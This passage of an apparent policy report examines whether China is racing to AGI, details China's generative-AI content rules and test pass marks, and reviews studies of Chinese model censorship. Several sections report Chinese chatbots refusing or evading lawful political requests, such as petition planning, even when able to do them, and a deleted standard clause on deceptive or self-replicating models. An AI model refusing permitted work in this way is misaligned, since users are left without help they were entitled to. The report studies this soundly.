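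Much of the evidence comes from people answering the slightly different question of whether China is racing to AGI at all. Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several AI experts long insisted China wasn't "AGI-pilled", slang for expecting AGI within years and thinking it will transform the world. People often apply the term to China's government and labs together, although the two talk about AI very differently.

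### The money in ChinaTalk's debate

ChinaTalk's imaginary believer and sceptic argue about companies and investors as well as the government. The believer's best evidence comes from the weeks after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, when the company's Liang Wenfeng met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi. Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI". Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) on cloud and AI hardware over three years, more than its total capital spending in the previous decade, and called AGI its ultimate goal. Even Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a venture capitalist who had dismissed AGI advocates as delusional, said DeepSeek was almost making him believe.

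A sceptic would note that the best seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD. Liang and Li reportedly discussed the government's annual work report, which then promoted wide use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers. Alibaba's promised spending averages about $17.5 billion a year, a third of what Google spent in 2024 and less than a quarter of what Amazon spent. Microsoft had put $14 billion into OpenAI, while Moonshot had received $1 billion from Alibaba. Liang complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns.

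The sceptic mentions political control mainly when discussing Baidu's long wait to release its chatbot, which was a delay to deployment. The sceptic says nobody in China was building enormous clusters because of a lack of "belief in AGI". This explanation is close to the view in this section, although it gives chips a smaller role than most people would.

The figures are from early 2025, and some are out of date. Zhipu and MiniMax have since gone public, but Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports that Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion in total, including its public offering. The gap with OpenAI was therefore still very large.

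### Why officials and founders talk differently

In *Does China care about AGI?*, Kyle Chan (2026) calls the contrast between Chinese policymakers and founders a puzzle. Zhipu's Zhang Peng says the company exists to find out what AGI is. Yang Zhilin named Moonshot after the "moonshot" of reaching it. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke for 25 minutes about going beyond AGI to a superintelligence that improves itself. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* reported that leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke in January 2026 at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that Zhipu hosted with Tsinghua University.

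Not every company shares this enthusiasm. Baidu's Robin Li has said that the best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there, and Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI has retreated from building foundation models. Still, few senior Chinese officials, if any, talk like Eddie Wu. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the officials as "laser-focused" on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

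Chan offers three explanations for the officials' attitude:

- **They are unsure how fast AI will progress.** In February 2026 Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, predicted that AI would automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. A senior DeepSeek researcher, in what Chan calls a rare warning, gave 10 to 20 years.
- **They don't expect the winner to take everything.** Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told the AGI-Next summit that once someone proves a technical route works, Chinese teams can quickly replicate it.
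- **They think of AI as a general-purpose technology.** Nobody "won" the internet, Chan points out, and countries competed over who could make the most of it.

None of these three beliefs is a fear about stability or Party rule. Officials who held all three could neglect AGI without giving up anything they wanted.

The confidence about catching up is the most fragile of the three. Chinese labs have stayed within months of American ones so far, but recursive self-improvement could let the leader pull away. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese developers are already trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. If officials came to believe that a late start could leave China permanently behind, they would have a reason to race that they don't have now.

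Chan also thinks the few official texts that mention AGI use the term for something more ordinary, and cites the 2023 People's Daily article that explained the Chinese term. But the passage Chan translates says general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can draw inferences "in a human-like way", which is closer to the American idea than Chan allows. According to ChinaTalk, the article also said the technology was at an early stage, so it is better evidence that officials thought AGI was distant than that they meant something different by it.

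The 2026 Five-Year Plan further weakens the translation argument. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab notes in ChinaTalk that the plan lists AGI separately from "general-purpose large models", so its drafters apparently considered the two different. Even so, Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

### Signs of a state race

A government could hide its intentions, so Chan also looks at what Beijing does. Chan doubts Beijing has a secret programme, partly because state-run institutes have AGI in their names and officials let founders discuss AGI freely. Three policies seem more informative.

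Chan argues that Beijing is not racing to build AGI. A racing government would have rushed to import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as the United States would sell, but Beijing has let in only some while protecting China's own chip industry. It also hasn't taken over Alibaba's and Tencent's data centres to pool their chips, and the national computing network is a long-term project to make better use of scattered facilities. Beijing promotes open-source AI, and the leading labs keep publishing their best models, which a racing government would want kept secret.

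The last of these signs may be changing. Lab leaders at the 2026 World AI Conference said the government wasn't pressing them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. But Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models. Such restrictions could be a first step towards a race or ordinary retaliation for American controls.

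The chip policy is good evidence against a sprint, though a government preparing for a long race might also accept slower progress now to escape dependence on Nvidia. The policy also counts against the view that politics does not affect how fast the frontier moves. If a lab wants more H200s than officials will let it import, a political decision is limiting its training, even though the motive is self-reliance rather than censorship or fear of unemployment. Chip shortages and politics are therefore not fully separate explanations for slower progress.

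### An American story about China

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge writes in the chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that the real race to AGI is between American companies, and that these companies use the prospect of a Chinese AGI to justify it.

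The journalist Yi-Ling Liu gives a history of American warnings about competition with China in Transformer, drawing on a paper written with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would leave the United States behind China. In 2024, opponents of a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models said that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded their website.

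Politicians also describe AI as a race with China. Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, has said the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip played on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* (2026).

American companies' financial interest is a good reason to distrust what they say about China, but they could still be right. Establishing what China is doing requires the kind of evidence Chan collects. Eddie Wu's presentation shows that AGI itself is not just an American preoccupation.

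*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it "plausible" that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He uses the word "fiction" for the claim that China is already racing for that advantage.

### The state and its companies

ChinaTalk ends its debate by criticising its own question, "Is China racing to AGI?", for treating a country as a single actor. A state and a company can each race, so the question needs a separate answer for each.

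The Chinese state is probably not racing to AGI, but some Chinese companies could be. Yang Zhilin has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". But a company can want AGI very much without racing. *Against racing to AGI* says that a racer should also try to slow its competitors, whereas DeepSeek and Moonshot publish models that competitors can study and build on. Publishing might still be a good strategy for a company in second place that needs users and recruits, so it doesn't show that the two companies aren't racing.

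Confusing companies' views with the Party-state's leads to bad inferences. For example, Johnson's article for the Jamestown Foundation (2025) cites Eddie Wu's claim that AGI is a certainty as a sign that the Party-state now considers AGI attainable. But Wu runs a company that sells computing power, so he has good commercial reasons to say this whatever officials think.

A national plan full of applications is weak evidence about what researchers are building, because labs don't work only on what officials talk about. Qian describes state-backed labs "creatively interpreting" AI Plus to justify research aimed at AGI. A lab can describe the same project as a step toward AGI when it recruits researchers and as a tool for manufacturing when it applies for public money.

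One objection is that a state can let its companies race toward AGI without racing itself, and the result might be much the same for anyone worried about AGI. The American government doesn't run an AGI project either, and American labs race with private money.

Chinese companies also get public money without a national decision to pursue AGI. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (2026) describes a central government that hasn't settled on one approach to AI and supports several. A national AI fund started with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). Local officials win promotion through visible successes, so cities compete for AI companies by offering vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting computing power. Some of this money presumably reaches companies whose founders want AGI.

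The usual reply is that companies can't get far in such a race without the state's full support, since only the state could gather China's scattered chips into a few huge clusters. Public money is spread thinly, and most of it is meant for other things. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, pays a company one million yuan for making a model open-source and five million for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry.

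The reply is convincing about the scale of any race today. American labs manage without a state project because investors and big technology companies give them enormous sums, and Chinese labs have no equivalent funding. But the reply doesn't prove that politics has no effect on the frontier. Investors might be cautious partly because they remember what the Party did to Jack Ma. And a lab with little outside capital depends more on sales, and rules on products can reduce those sales.

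The view also allows for sudden change, because if China is held back mainly by a lack of chips and disbelief in AGI, the disbelief could fade quickly once officials changed their minds. ChinaTalk said it would reconsider its verdict if the government or major investors began concentrating resources and talking differently in public. By July 2026, its podcast was discussing possible futures for the labs, from being left alone to full nationalisation, in *Kimi and Xi*.

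### Where the three views disagree

The views make different predictions on five points:

| Disputed point | Fear for its rule keeps the Party out of the race | The Party expects to have AGI and control | Politics affects use, not the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do content rules make models less capable? | They may, and the Party would accept the loss | Not much, and they help shape how AGI behaves | Not much, because they mainly change what chatbots say |
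| Do fears about jobs reach the labs? | Yes, if officials expect AGI to cause mass unemployment | No, because the Party expects to contain any unrest | No, they only slow automation in workplaces |
| Does the state use its leverage over companies to slow them or push them? | To slow them as they approach AGI | To push them, under closer supervision | To steer them towards applications, leaving training largely alone |
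| Does fear of losing control of AI limit training? | Yes, before anyone reaches AGI | No, though officials may demand a say in it | No, while officials think AGI is distant |
| Which priority gives way under pressure? | Speed | Neither, unless control proves harder than expected | Rules on products, if they start to cost too much growth |

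## What the content rules require of a chatbot developer

Whether content rules make Chinese models less capable depends partly on when developers have to follow them. Most of the rules apply when a company offers a chatbot to the public, but some concern training data that the company chose months earlier. The government's Interim Measures for generative AI are legally binding, while the detailed pass marks come from a national standard that is only recommended. Outsiders know about enforcement largely from lawyers and unnamed people in the industry.

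### What the law covers

The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures in July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. Anyone providing generative AI must uphold "core socialist values", an official list of virtues such as patriotism and harmony. In AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), this duty consists mostly of bans on what a chatbot may produce, including content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. The same clause bans obscenity, the promotion of terrorism, and "fake and harmful information", so it combines political censorship with moderation that companies do in most countries.

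A company is legally responsible for its chatbot's output as the producer of that content. If the company discovers illegal output, it must stop the output, correct the model (for instance, by further training), and report the problem to regulators.

The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there are exempt. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads this exemption as covering research and internal applications. A lab can therefore train a very large model and use it for its own research without filing, and the Measures set no limit on a model's size or ability. They also don't mention publishing a model's weights, so it is unclear whether posting a model for anyone to download counts as offering a service.

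Filing is compulsory only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" (roughly, those that could influence what many people think or help them organise). An earlier draft would have required a security assessment for every public service, according to the Library of Congress (2023). Officials interpret the narrower wording broadly. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a ChinaTalk article based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, found that the filing requirement generally covers all public chatbots and image generators. Industry insiders said it might also cover some products meant only for businesses.

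The research exemption is less useful to a lab that plans to launch its model later. A provider must have lawful sources for its pre-training data, and inspectors can ask it to explain them. These rules would apply to a model trained under the exemption once it became a public chatbot, so the lab would need to consider them before training. It would not need to do so for a purely experimental model or one it will offer only abroad.

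### The 31 risks

The pass marks are in national standard GB/T 45654-2025, not in the Measures. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated it. It is a recommended standard, so companies have no legal duty to follow it, but they submit much of the paperwork it describes when they file a chatbot. Some of the companies that take the tests helped write them. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the organisations that drafted the standard include DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, as well as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

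The standard lists 31 risks in training data and chatbot output. Eight are violations of core socialist values and nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial offences, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, serious inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter mainly for services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

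Only three of the 31 content bans are plainly political: those on inciting subversion, harming national security or the national image, and encouraging separatism or undermining stability. Officials could also use some of the others against political speech, especially the ban on "false and harmful information". The ban on pornography has little to do with politics.

The standard requires more keywords and test questions for the first two groups than for the rest, so counting categories understates how much politics matters. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer of the 2024 draft, concluded that political censorship was "the bottom line".

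The 31 risks do not include an AI escaping human control. The standard is based on a February 2024 technical document that told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people or replicate themselves, but the drafters removed that passage.

### Choosing and cleaning the data

Before collecting training data, a developer checks a random sample from each source, such as a website, a data supplier or an open-source dataset. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning it contains any of the first 29 risks, the developer must not collect data from that source. It repeats the check after collection and must leave out any source that fails.

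The limit applies to the source as a whole. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 pages from a foreign news site and finds that 60 contain forbidden material. That is 6 percent, so the developer can't use any of the site, including the other 940 pages. If only 40 pages had contained such material, the developer could have filtered them out and used the rest.

Next, the developer filters all the data, using keywords, human checks or classifiers (models trained to sort material into categories). An assessor then manually checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be free of the listed risks. The assessor also uses software to check at least 10 percent of the data of each type, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be free of those risks. A dataset of a billion text documents could therefore pass the manual check with 160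 bad items in a sample of 4,000, and the software would have to check at least 100 million documents.

The developer also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under core socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums add up to only 2,500, so the developer has a lot of freedom over the rest. It can use the keywords to filter training data and, after launch, to spot forbidden requests from users.

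The rules also apply to the people who label training examples, who must pass an assessment that covers the relevant laws. A second person must approve every label meant to make the model safer. If a reviewer finds illegal content in a batch of examples meant to teach the model a skill, the developer must discard the whole batch.

### Testing the answers

Once it has a model, the developer tests it with three banks of questions, all of which it must update at least once a month:

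| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum number drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for software checks | At least 90 percent of answers free of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | No more than 5 percent refused |

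News reports sometimes confuse these tests. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025), for example, applied the 95 percent refusal threshold to the 2,000-question bank. A model may answer the questions in that bank if its answers are acceptable. The refusal test uses a separate bank, which covers only core socialist values and discrimination.

The 90 percent mark applies to what the model itself produces, before any other software alters it. A developer therefore can't pass by adding a filter to a model that often gives forbidden answers. It has to change the model or choose the training data so that the model rarely gives such answers.

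### How likely a model is to pass

In the refusal test, 95 percent of 300 questions is 285, so the model can fail to refuse at most 15. Because the questions are a random sample, a model can pass or fail partly by luck. Suppose it would refuse a share *p* of all the questions it ought to refuse. If the bank is large and each question is an independent draw, the chance of exactly *k* refusals is:

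C(300, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(300 − *k*)

Here C(300, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from 300. Adding up the results for every *k* from 285 to 300 gives the chance of passing:

| Share the model truly refuses | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 93 percent | About 10 percent |
| 95 percent | About 57 percent |
| 97 percent | About 98 percent |

A model that exactly meets the standard would fail more than two times in five, so a sensible developer aims higher. (With a bank of only 500 questions, the 300 drawn would be most of the bank, and luck would matter less.)

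Making the model refuse more often would raise its score on these 300 questions, but the model may refuse no more than 15 of the 300 questions in the other bank. That bank includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, so the developer can't block whole subjects. For example, a chatbot might have to explain how the National People's Congress works but refuse to help someone plan its overthrow.

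Making a model slightly more cautious can fail in the same way. For example, a model that refuses 93 percent of forbidden questions and 3 percent of legitimate ones has about a 10 percent chance of passing the first test and a 98 percent chance of passing the second. If the developer makes it more cautious, and the refusal rates rise to 97 and 7 percent, the two chances swap. In both cases, the model has only about a 10 percent chance of passing both tests. If the developer instead teaches it to distinguish the two kinds of question better, so that it refuses 97 percent of forbidden questions and 3 percent of legitimate ones, its chance of passing both rises to about 96 percent.

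These tests are easier to pass than they look, because developers write the questions and usually run the tests themselves. A developer whose model refuses 93 percent of forbidden questions would have about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once if it drew ten separate samples. Bit Wise also points out that the tests use simple questions and don't require anyone to try to trick the model. A chatbot could pass and still answer a forbidden question disguised as academic research.

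### Getting permission to launch

Lawyers at Fangda Partners write in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a generative AI product that needs filing goes through two procedures, one with the central CAC for the algorithm and another with a provincial CAC office for the generative AI service (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed called the first largely a formality and the second much harder.

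For the second filing, the company submits its user agreement, labelling rules, keyword list, test questions and a report on its own safety assessment. It also creates accounts that let officials try the model before launch. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced this testing, but they didn't know to whom. The CAC doesn't publish what it tests, though all the insiders Bit Wise spoke to expected political and other content to come first.

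Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cites lawyers who said many companies only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan argues that regulators have in practice used registration as a licence by not accepting it until they were satisfied. For public chatbots, the lawyers' accounts of repeated testing fit Sheehan's description better.

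One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always change its model and try again. Some companies may still be stuck in this process for a long time. The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, and developers had filed for about 45 percent of them. Research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have intended to offer them to the public.

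In February 2026, Beijing officials announced that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time in the city from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This is the city's own figure, and it doesn't show how much of the time companies spent retraining their models.

### Coaching for the test

People familiar with the process told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that specialised agencies had emerged to prepare developers for the tests, according to 9to5Mac. NetEase, a Chinese technology company, sells such services and warns that provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard requires. Bit Wise reports that NetEase advises developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent.

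NetEase has an interest in making the process sound difficult, but its advice to aim for 97 percent is good even if officials apply the published pass mark, because a model that averages 95 percent would often fail by chance.

Other reports give much larger numbers. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal in 2024, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024), that the CAC required 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. These figures are from before the current standard took effect and may describe what officials asked of particular companies. In another news report, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, staff at groups that help companies through the process confirmed that the CAC also limited refusals.

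Developers may find it easier to break the rules on training data than the rules on answers, because officials can test a chatbot's answers but can't easily inspect all its training data. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing, cited by Bit Wise, argued that companies might use forbidden data and hide it. CSET also doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

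### After launch

The company's duties continue after the chatbot is public. Under the standard, it should monitor what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that companies had to cut off a user after three improper questions in a row or five in a day. The current standard lets the company set the number. The company should also repeat its in-house assessment after every important update, but the standard does not define "important", which matters to a company that changes its model every few weeks.

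Many companies have completed the process. The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024 and 346 services, including DeepSeek and Baidu's ERNIE, by the end of March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the total at 748 by the end of 2025. Another 435 applications had gone through a separate registration for products that run on a model someone else had already filed.

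The CAC listed 48 more services for January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Later notices it logged added 72 in May and 120 in July, bringing the total to 988. So the process doesn't keep many products off the market permanently, although the total doesn't show how long each one waited or how much its developer had to change it.

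### Penalties and changes in 2026

A company that breaks the Measures faces penalties under China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws have no relevant penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. The Measures don't provide for stopping a lab's training.

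Developers can also face criminal prosecution. In January 2026 a court heard an appeal in the case of an AI service provider convicted over pornographic content. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, called it the country's first such criminal conviction. An amended Cybersecurity Law also took effect in January 2026.

The CAC began checking more actively for companies that had skipped the process. On 30 April it launched a four-month campaign, whose first phase covered unfiled models, weak content review and unsafe training data, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026). By 6 July officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, according to the July issue of Merits & Tree's digest. Many of these cases may have involved unlabelled deepfakes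 or other violations unrelated to filing. Officials also removed nine open-source datasets, so the campaign reached training data, but on a far smaller scale.

Filing also spread to AI that runs on a phone instead of in a data centre. On 15 July the CAC announced that seven such services had completed filing, including Apple Intelligence, for which Apple had made a deal with Alibaba. The standard requires a keyword filter on the phone itself, which the company must update when the phone is online. New rules on chatbots that imitate human companions took effect the same day. They forbid companies to design such products to replace real social contact or make users dependent on them.

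The authorities may eventually exempt some products from the full process. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering reserving the most thorough checks for high-risk models. In July 2026 the committee responsible for the content standard published a draft method for classifying and grading AI applications by security, summarised in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026). The CAC could use these grades to decide which chatbots to test before launch.

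## Whether content rules make Chinese models less capable

The content rules could make Chinese models worse in four ways:

- The people who write test questions and negotiate with officials could be improving the next model instead.
- Filters may remove useful knowledge from the training data along with forbidden material.
- Political tuning (extra training that teaches a model what not to say) might also damage its reasoning or its code.
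- A company may have to withhold from the public something its model can do.

Researchers have mostly measured refusals, because they are easy to count. But a chatbot that won't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown may still be excellent at mathematics, so refusal rates are weak evidence of the first three effects.

### How often Chinese models refuse

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time.

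Chinese and American models might differ because Chinese developers have worse technology or more cautious customers. To check, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, where the difference was much smaller. They also note that the version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the 2023 rules took effect, which may explain why it refused so little. But ChatGLM also has academic origins, and one model isn't enough evidence to establish what the rules caused.

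Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models more precisely. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The models refused this share of the English requests:

| Models | About China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place |
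|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 | 86.1 percent | 24.0 percent | 28.5 percent |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9 percent | 0.0 percent | 0.3 percent |

Kimi produced a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but recommended official channels instead when the cities were Chinese. Since Kimi was able to plan the Canadian petition, its refusal to do the same for Chinese cities doesn't show a lack of ability.

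The Chinese models also refused 60 percent of requests to organise people, compared with 33 percent of requests to express an opinion. They refused 54 percent of requests to organise people in support of the government. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly classified 95 percent of the requests for simple criticism as involving no organising. The Chinese models had refused 42 percent of such requests even though they could distinguish criticism from organising.

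The study can't separate the effect of Chinese law from the effects of training data or of a company's own caution. American models, too, refused more requests about China. Liu and colleagues also compared political requests with other harmful ones, and found that the Chinese models' extra caution about politics was not statistically significant and disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The comparison of how each model handles requests about different countries is much stronger evidence.

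Counting refusals also misses evasive answers. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, 23 percent of the answers to political requests avoided the task without openly refusing, compared with 2 percent in English.

### The app, the online service and the downloaded model

A company can censor a model by changing its weights or by adding a filter outside it. Only changing the weights can make the model less capable, because a filter deletes answers without affecting the model's ability to produce them.

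Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, tested the DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen apps with accounts set to New York. RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes asking DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. The app named several scientists, then erased the whole answer as it began to write the name of Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the peace prize. The model had the name, and something in the app apparently removed it. The apps gave almost identical results in Chinese, English, French and Japanese, so using them abroad or in another language did little to avoid the censorship.

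Downloading a model removes the app's filter but not all the censorship. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the published weights of DeepSeek-R1 without any outside filter for *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Since there was no outside filter, the refusals must have come from the weights. R1's visible reasoning sometimes contained a full plan for the program, followed by a one-line refusal.

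*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research that also found differences between DeepSeek's online service and local copies. R1's political refusals persisted across languages and passed to models trained on its answers.

*Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (Chen, 2025) reports a far larger difference. DeepSeek Chat answered 12.7 percent of 300 political questions, while R1 answered 99.3 percent. But this is weak evidence about what the online filter does, because it compares two different models and comes from a high-school student's small study.

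Some models' answers also vary with the language used. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025), from the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Moonshot's model agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. This fits a broader pattern. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) found that 14 models from China, Russia and the West censored political information mostly for their home audiences.

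None of these studies compared one model's answers to the same questions in a Chinese account, a foreign account and a downloaded copy. That comparison would take little effort and would show how much of the censorship a company adds after training.

### Staff and delay

Staff time is the easiest burden to estimate roughly. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) repeats the CAC's reported requirements from 2024, which add up to as many as 80,000 questions. If writing and checking each question took five minutes, the whole set would take about 6,700 hours, or a little over three years of one person's work.

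For a lab with 200 technical staff, that is less than 2 percent of a year's labour. If research slowed in proportion, the lab would lose about a week a year. Updating the questions, filtering data and retraining the model add to the work, but even five times as much work would slow the lab by only about a month a year. The delay could also be smaller, because a lab can pay an agency to write questions or have a model draft them. A start-up with 20 engineers would find the same work much harder.

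Waiting for permission to launch can set a lab back more if it needs the revenue or user data from one model to train the next. There is no good public estimate of how often that happens.

### Knowledge lost from the training data

Filtering the training data could do more lasting damage. Ball and Hackemann point out that a model can't produce information missing from its original training data unless someone supplies it later, in further training or in a prompt. Companies do filter the data. Pan and Xu quote a CAC account of a 2025 campaign in which BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted stricter rules for collecting web pages.

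Some Chinese models get political facts wrong. In Pan and Xu's test, about 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers in Chinese were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM were wrong only about 8 percent of the time, which is within the American models' range.

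A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model lacks a fact or has learned to avoid it. DeepSeek produced a list of laureates that was then erased, which suggests that at least some forbidden knowledge remains in the model despite the filters.

Comparing Chinese models with American ones may also understate the capability lost to content rules, because American models learn from censored Chinese text too. Fortune (2026), reporting on a paper in Nature, described how Chinese propaganda gets into open training data. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found evidence of censorship bias in every model it tested.

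Any loss in science or general knowledge seems small. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89.8 percent. Losses are more plausible in modern Chinese history, politics and journalism. The rule that excludes whole websites could also remove harmless articles about business or medicine, but a model can learn most of their content from other sources.

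### Reasoning and code

CAISI has published the most useful comparisons of general ability. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. The gap varied greatly by task:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity challenges | 71 percent | 32 percent |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78 percent | 44 percent |
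| Abstract puzzles | 79 percent | 46 percent |
| Olympiad-style science problems | 79 percent | 74 percent |
| Stanford student mathematics problems | 99 percent | 96 percent |

CAISI also combined all its tests into a single scale, on which GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead gives it about 14 times DeepSeek's odds. On a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

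Political tuning probably doesn't explain most of this gap, since programming and abstract puzzles have little to do with politics. The small difference in mathematics is weak evidence, however, because nearly all recent models get almost full marks on those problems, so the test can't distinguish between them.

Factors other than censorship also affect the gap between Chinese and American models, so its size doesn't show how much censorship harms capability. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) links a possible lag of up to nine months to chip shortages, export controls and American efforts to stop distillation. Distillation can also make Chinese models look better. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress in AI depends on capabilities taken from American models. If so, copying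 could be compensating for harm from censorship and making it harder to detect.

Comparing versions of the same model avoids some of these problems. CAISI found R1-0528, an update of DeepSeek-R1, to be the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Yet it solved 44.6 percent of a set of real software problems, up from 25.4 percent for the original R1, and its score on the Stanford mathematics problems rose from 75.0 to 87.6 percent. A lab can therefore add censorship and still make large gains, though DeepSeek improved the model in other ways at the same time, so the censorship may still have lowered its scores.

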